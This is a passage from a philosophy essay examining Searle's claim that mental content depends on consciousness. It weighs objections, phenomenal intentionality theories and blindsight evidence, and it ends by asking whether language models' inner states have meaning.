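The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Whatever Mira does to get water also gets her H₂O, so her behaviour doesn't show which of the two she wants. She might say that she wants water and not H₂O, but then we need to know what she means by those words. Searle adds that even a perfect "brain-o-scope" wouldn't be enough, because we would still need a law connecting what we saw in her neurons with a desire for water.

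The neurons may determine the aspect even if we need such a law to infer it. An engineer also has to infer from a computer's voltages which program it is running, yet the voltages and their connections determine which program it is. Searle insists that his point is not about what we can know. But he also holds that neurons are causally sufficient for conscious thoughts, which have aspects, although no description of the neurons mentions any. So the absence of aspects from the description is a poor reason to think that neurons can't determine them without consciousness.

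His example also fits his opponents' view fairly well. "Water" and "H₂O" refer to the same stuff, so they differ only in how a thinker uses them. Mira could connect one inner state with thirst, taps and rain, and another with hydrogen and chemistry lessons. Relations among symbols capture this kind of difference well, even if they can't determine what the symbols refer to.

Searle's answer relies on an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine that all of a speaker's behaviour fits more than one translation of her words. "Rabbit" might mean a rabbit or a stage in the life history of a rabbit. Searle considers a zombie, a creature that behaves as we do but has no consciousness, and says there is no fact about which of these it means. People do mean one rather than the other, so he concludes that consciousness must make the difference. This conclusion follows only if consciousness can determine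 which one a person means when behaviour and neurons can't.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle tacitly builds consciousness into the notion of an aspect. Searle says that an aspect must matter to the agent. If this means that she must experience it, his third step already contains his conclusion. If it means only that the aspect affects what she infers and does, an unconscious system might meet the condition.

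### What "could become conscious" means

In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore criticize the sixth step of Searle's argument. They don't dispute the claims about aspects, and they agree with Searle that unconscious states can really be about things. Someone who puts sugar in her coffee to sweeten it, for example, acts for that reason even if the thought never crosses her mind. But they think Searle chooses consciousness only because he can't think of anything else that would separate real content from the "as if" kind. In their view, he has given no more reason to choose consciousness than to choose humidity or the time of day.

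Their main objection concerns the word "possible". Their example is a technical rule of grammar that, on some theories, every English speaker follows unconsciously. If Searle means only that we can conceive of someone being conscious of the rule, no linguist will disagree. Linguists can also accept that someone could have a conscious thought with the same content, since they have such thoughts themselves when they study the rule. His claim threatens their theories only if he means that the very state in an English-speaking child's head, and not just one like it, could have been conscious.

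Fodor and Lepore doubt that this is always so. Mira's doubt that it will rain could not have been a belief that it will rain, because its role in her mind is part of what makes it a doubt. Making a state conscious also changes its role, so the result may be a different state.

They illustrate this with words on the tip of the tongue. People who can't quite recall a word tend to guess others with the same first letter and number of syllables. One theory gives each word a level of excitation between 0 and 1, and a threshold above which the person is conscious of it. Suppose the threshold for "chiliagon" is 0.6. When its excitation is 0.5, Mira guesses "chameleon", and when it rises to 0.7, she says "chiliagon". Perhaps the same state has become conscious. Or perhaps a different state has replaced it, and the first could no more have been conscious than a whisper could have been a shout of the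 same words. Searle's principle requires that it always be the same state, but he does not show that it is.

Fodor and Lepore admit that the objection is technical, and Searle can avoid it. His seventh step requires only that the unconscious state can *cause* a conscious one, and a cause need not be identical with its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that he sometimes writes as if the unconscious state itself must be accessible, but that his argument uses the causal version.

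The causal version has a different problem. A bag of salted peanuts can cause Mira to want water, under exactly that aspect, but the peanuts aren't an unconscious desire for water. Searle needs to say which causes of conscious thoughts count as unconscious thoughts. He could require that these causes also guide her behaviour and combine with her other beliefs, as desires do. But then those connections would explain much of why a state counts as a desire for water, and a defender of unconscious content will ask why they can't explain all of it, without any link to consciousness.

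Fodor and Lepore set aside a weaker principle, that a creature with no capacity for consciousness can't have any states with content. They find it plausible but irrelevant to cognitive science, which studies creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. But it matters for a machine that may never be conscious. Their criticism of Searle therefore doesn't help show that such a machine could have content, although they point out that he hasn't explained why it couldn't.

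### Content from experience

Defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory try to explain what Searle left unexplained. They hold that some states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them, and that all other content derives at least partly from these states. They argue, as Woodward does, that causal relations alone can't explain why a state represents anything. Having an experience of red, by contrast, is in their view enough to make red seem present.

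Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave a well-known argument for the theory in 2002. They begin with perception. Someone who sees a red pen on a table experiences the red as belonging to the pen, and the pen as lying at a certain place in the room. They then claim that conscious thoughts also have a distinctive feel, and that there is something it is like, for example, to wonder whether to cook meatloaf for dinner.

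Suppose Mira has a twin whose experiences match hers throughout their lives, whatever the twin's surroundings. By the claim about perception, things look the same to both. Both also have the feeling of accepting what they see, so they share beliefs about what is in front of them. They share the experience of wondering and judging too, so Horgan and Tienson conclude that the twins share many beliefs about things they don't see.

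The argument supports at most the claim that *some* content comes from experience. Mira has many beliefs she isn't thinking about, and defenders of the theory treat these differently.

| View | Mira's belief about Denver while she sleeps | Early stages of visual processing, which nobody is aware of |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | has content because it can cause conscious thoughts | no content |
| Horgan and Tienson | has content because of its functional links with conscious states | at least some have content, which depends on conscious states |
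| Uriah Kriegel | has content if an ideal interpreter would ascribe it | at least some have content in the same way |
| Angela Mendelovici | no content while she isn't thinking it | content only if they involve experience that she isn't aware of |

Mendelovici's position is the simplest, but it conflicts with the ordinary view that people still believe things while asleep. The other positions keep that view by including functional links or interpretation in their explanations.

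Kriegel has a separate argument about things that don't exist. People can think about Bigfoot, but nobody can stand in a relation to something that doesn't exist, so thinking about a thing can't consist in standing in a relation to it. Kriegel suggests that thinking about Bigfoot is being in a certain conscious state, which a person can be in whether or not Bigfoot exists. This avoids a difficulty for causal theories, since no Bigfoot ever caused a thought. But it makes Mira's thought about her car equally independent of the car, and we still need to know what connects the two.

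### Two people listening to the news

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson compares Jacques, who speaks only French, with Jack, who speaks only English, as they listen to the same news broadcast in French. Both hear the same sounds, but Jacques's experience is different because he understands them. Strawson concludes that there is an experience of understanding beyond the experience of the sounds. Searle's man has this experience with English but not with Chinese.

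Jacques and Jack do have different experiences, but the difference has several possible explanations. Jacques hears where one word ends and the next begins, while Jack hears a continuous stream. The news may also alarm Jacques or give him mental images. And if there is a further experience of understanding, Jacques's understanding might cause it rather than consist of it. Brie Gertler made a similar point against another argument for the theory, suggesting that content might give rise to experience rather than the reverse.

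Strawson and others also claim that only experience can settle what a thought refers to. When Mira sees her car, a chain of causes runs from the car through the light to her eyes and brain, and the causal facts alone don't determine that she is thinking about the car rather than another link in the chain. Strawson appeals to what she *takes* her thought to be about, which he considers a matter of experience. Horgan, Kriegel and other defenders of the theory make a similar claim about Quine's example. They say that a Martian who knew every physical fact about us couldn't tell whether we were thinking of rabbits or of undetached rabbit parts, but that we experience the two thoughts differently.

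Saul Kripke's example of addition is a good test of this claim. An operation called "quus" gives the same answers as addition unless one of the numbers is 57 or more, in which case the answer is always 5. If Mira has never added numbers that large, everything she has done with "+" fits both operations. Yet the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 if she means addition and 5 if she means quus.

It is hard to see how Mira's experience could decide between them. There may be something it is like to understand "20 + 30", but this would have to settle the answers to infinitely many sums that she has never considered. Kripke argued that no feeling could do this. A defender can reply that the experience isn't a bare feeling like an itch, because Mira experiences that she means addition. But this reply assumes that she means addition, which is the fact we wanted to explain, and adds only that this fact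 is conscious.

Experience doesn't determine which particular thing a thought refers to either. Mira and her twin on the distant planet have exactly similar experiences of different cars. Brian Loar, who defends the theory, accepts this and says that experience only makes a thought *purport* to refer, while relations to the surroundings determine what it refers to. Some philosophers doubt that experience does even that much. Mendelovici's *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* (2023) discusses David Papineau's view that sensory experiences don't have truth conditions just because of their conscious features.

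If all the physical facts together don't determine content but experience does, then the physical facts don't determine which experiences we have either. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this implies dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical world. Searle in particular can't easily accept that, since he regards consciousness as a biological feature of the brain.

### Seeing without experience

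Damage to the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. In the early 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues asked one such patient, D.B., to guess about things he said he couldn't see. He could point towards them and tell an X from an O far better than chance, and he was surprised to learn how well he had done. Weiskrantz named this ability blindsight.

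In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tested whether another patient, G.Y., knew when he was right. A childhood road accident had destroyed most of the visual cortex on one side of his brain. In each trial, the researchers either showed a pattern in the blind part of his visual field or didn't. G.Y. said whether it had been there and then bet a small or a large sum, which he won if he was right and lost if he was wrong. He was right about 70% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, so he would have done best to bet the large sum every time. But he bet it on only about half of his correct answers, as if he didn't know they were better than guesses.

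A state in G.Y.'s brain varied with the presence of the pattern, guided his answers and was sometimes wrong. On theories that base content on causes and functions, this makes it a good candidate for having content. If he had no experience of the pattern, the state had this content without being conscious.

It is less certain that the blindsight patient had no awareness at all, because cautious people may bet small sums even when they have some idea of the answer. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is very poor conscious vision, which patients hesitate to describe as seeing. Other evidence for unconscious perception comes from people with normal sight. When experimenters flash a word and immediately cover it with a pattern, people say they saw no word, but it can still speed up their recognition of a related one. Critics have questioned these studies on similar grounds, since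 a person may glimpse more than she reports.

Searle accepted that blindsight occurs but denied that it was a counterexample to the connection principle. He held that such a state can still cause a conscious experience and that something merely blocks it. He gave the same reply about an imagined group of people whose brains had exactly our state of wanting water but could never make them conscious of it. This reply makes the principle hard to refute. It is also doubtful for G.Y., because the damage may have done more than block a signal. G.Y.'s answers may depend on other pathways from the eye, which perhaps never produced experiences even when his cortex was intact. If so, Searle has to deny that the surviving state is about the pattern, even though it can be accurate or inaccurate and G.Y. uses it to answer a question about the pattern.

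### Content and awareness of content

Dennett rejects the idea that conscious states are a special source of content. He holds that all intentionality is derived, including our own, because ascribing beliefs is a way to predict behaviour and never describes an intrinsic property. The chess computer he discusses therefore has intentionality in the same sense as we do.

Dennett also accuses Searle of confusing the claim that syntax can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce *consciousness* of meaning. He thinks the Chinese Room supports at most the second claim, because it relies on what the man in the room is aware of.

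The charge is fair about the whole system, since the man's ignorance doesn't settle what the system's states are about, but it is less fair about the man himself. If a slip said in Chinese that the building was on fire, he would follow the rules, hand back an answer and stay at his desk. The message has no effect on his desires or fears, so he is unlike someone who understands it without noticing that he does.

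Dennett's position is also open to question. If content depends on someone finding it useful to ascribe beliefs, that person must already have thoughts, and the content of those thoughts needs explaining too. Kriegel stops this regress by making his ideal interpreter conscious. Dennett would say that nothing needs to stop it, because usefulness doesn't depend on any special kind of original thought. A causal theorist need not accept either answer and can hold that some aboutness needs neither an interpreter nor consciousness, since a photograph of Turing is of Turing even if everyone who looks at it thinks it shows someone else.

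### The dispute over language models

Language models have revived this argument, and three recent papers take different sides. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) distinguishes structural meaning from conscious access to it. It argues that language models understand because they respond to the structure of meaning, whether or not they experience anything. Its example is the mathematical notion of a group. Once Évariste Galois had introduced it, groups had properties that nobody had thought of until later mathematicians discovered them.

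This shows that facts about groups don't depend on anyone being conscious of them, but not that a system can understand those facts without being conscious. The paper's appeal to Turing is stronger, but it amounts to the other-minds reply to the Chinese Room and, like that reply, leaves open whether good performance is all we mean by understanding.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious language model would not necessarily mean anything by its words. He imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result, but the signs mean nothing to the copier. Krzanowski thinks a model would also need commitments that could be right or wrong for the model itself, and he argues that the way current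 models work doesn't provide them.

The copier, a simpler version of the man in the room, illustrates the point well, but his case doesn't refute the phenomenal intentionality theory. His experience of the shapes has content, since he may misjudge the curve of a bird's wing. Defenders of the theory never claimed that being conscious of a sign is enough to know its meaning. They would say that he lacks the experience of understanding the sign, just as Jack lacks the experience of understanding the news. Krzanowski doesn't claim that meaning is possible without consciousness, either.

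In *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, Masi (2024; peer-reviewed 2026) argues that meaning *for a subject* plausibly requires conscious experience. He grants that cameras, bodies and human feedback may improve a system's "operational" competence with meaning, but denies that they explain why a symbol should mean anything to a subject. His example is Rubin's vase, a drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two faces. Since the ink stays the same whichever one we see, he thinks a mind must supply what the figure means.

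The drawing shows that marks alone don't determine how someone sees them, but not that consciousness makes the difference, because a program could also classify the figure as a vase at one moment and as faces at the next. Masi can answer that the program wouldn't *see* it as either. But if meaning "to a subject" already means meaning that someone experiences, his thesis is true by definition, and the argument is then about whether any other kind is worth calling meaning. On that point he and the Sassoli de Bianchis disagree less than they seem to, since both sides allow that a system without experience could be competent with meaning and differ over whether to call that understanding.

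### If the link holds, and if it fails

If all content depended on experience, a language model's printed words would keep their public meaning, but its inner states would have content only if the model was conscious or, on Searle's version, could become conscious. Those states could still track the weather or a game board and guide the model's output, as the Othello experiments showed for a game board. Neither evidence about the model's structure nor its success in reporting injected concepts would show that the states had content, unless it was also evidence of experience.

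The answer would also depend on the details of the theory. Horgan and Tienson hold that unconscious states get their content from links with the subject's own conscious states, so a system with no experiences would have no source of content. Kriegel holds that they get it from the conscious states of a possible ideal interpreter, so a model without any experience might still have states with content, although that content would be derived.

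A conscious model might also be in the copier's position. It might have experiences while processing the word "rain" that have nothing to do with rain. So even if we established that a model was conscious, we would still have to show that its experiences presented the things its words are about.

If genuine content doesn't require consciousness, a model's lack of experience is no objection to saying that its states are about rain, just as it may be no objection in G.Y.'s case. Whether the states are about rain would still depend on their causes, the model's training and what the model does with them. A system without consciousness might have beliefs about the weather, and perhaps understand a forecast, though by definition it would lack a conscious grasp of meaning.
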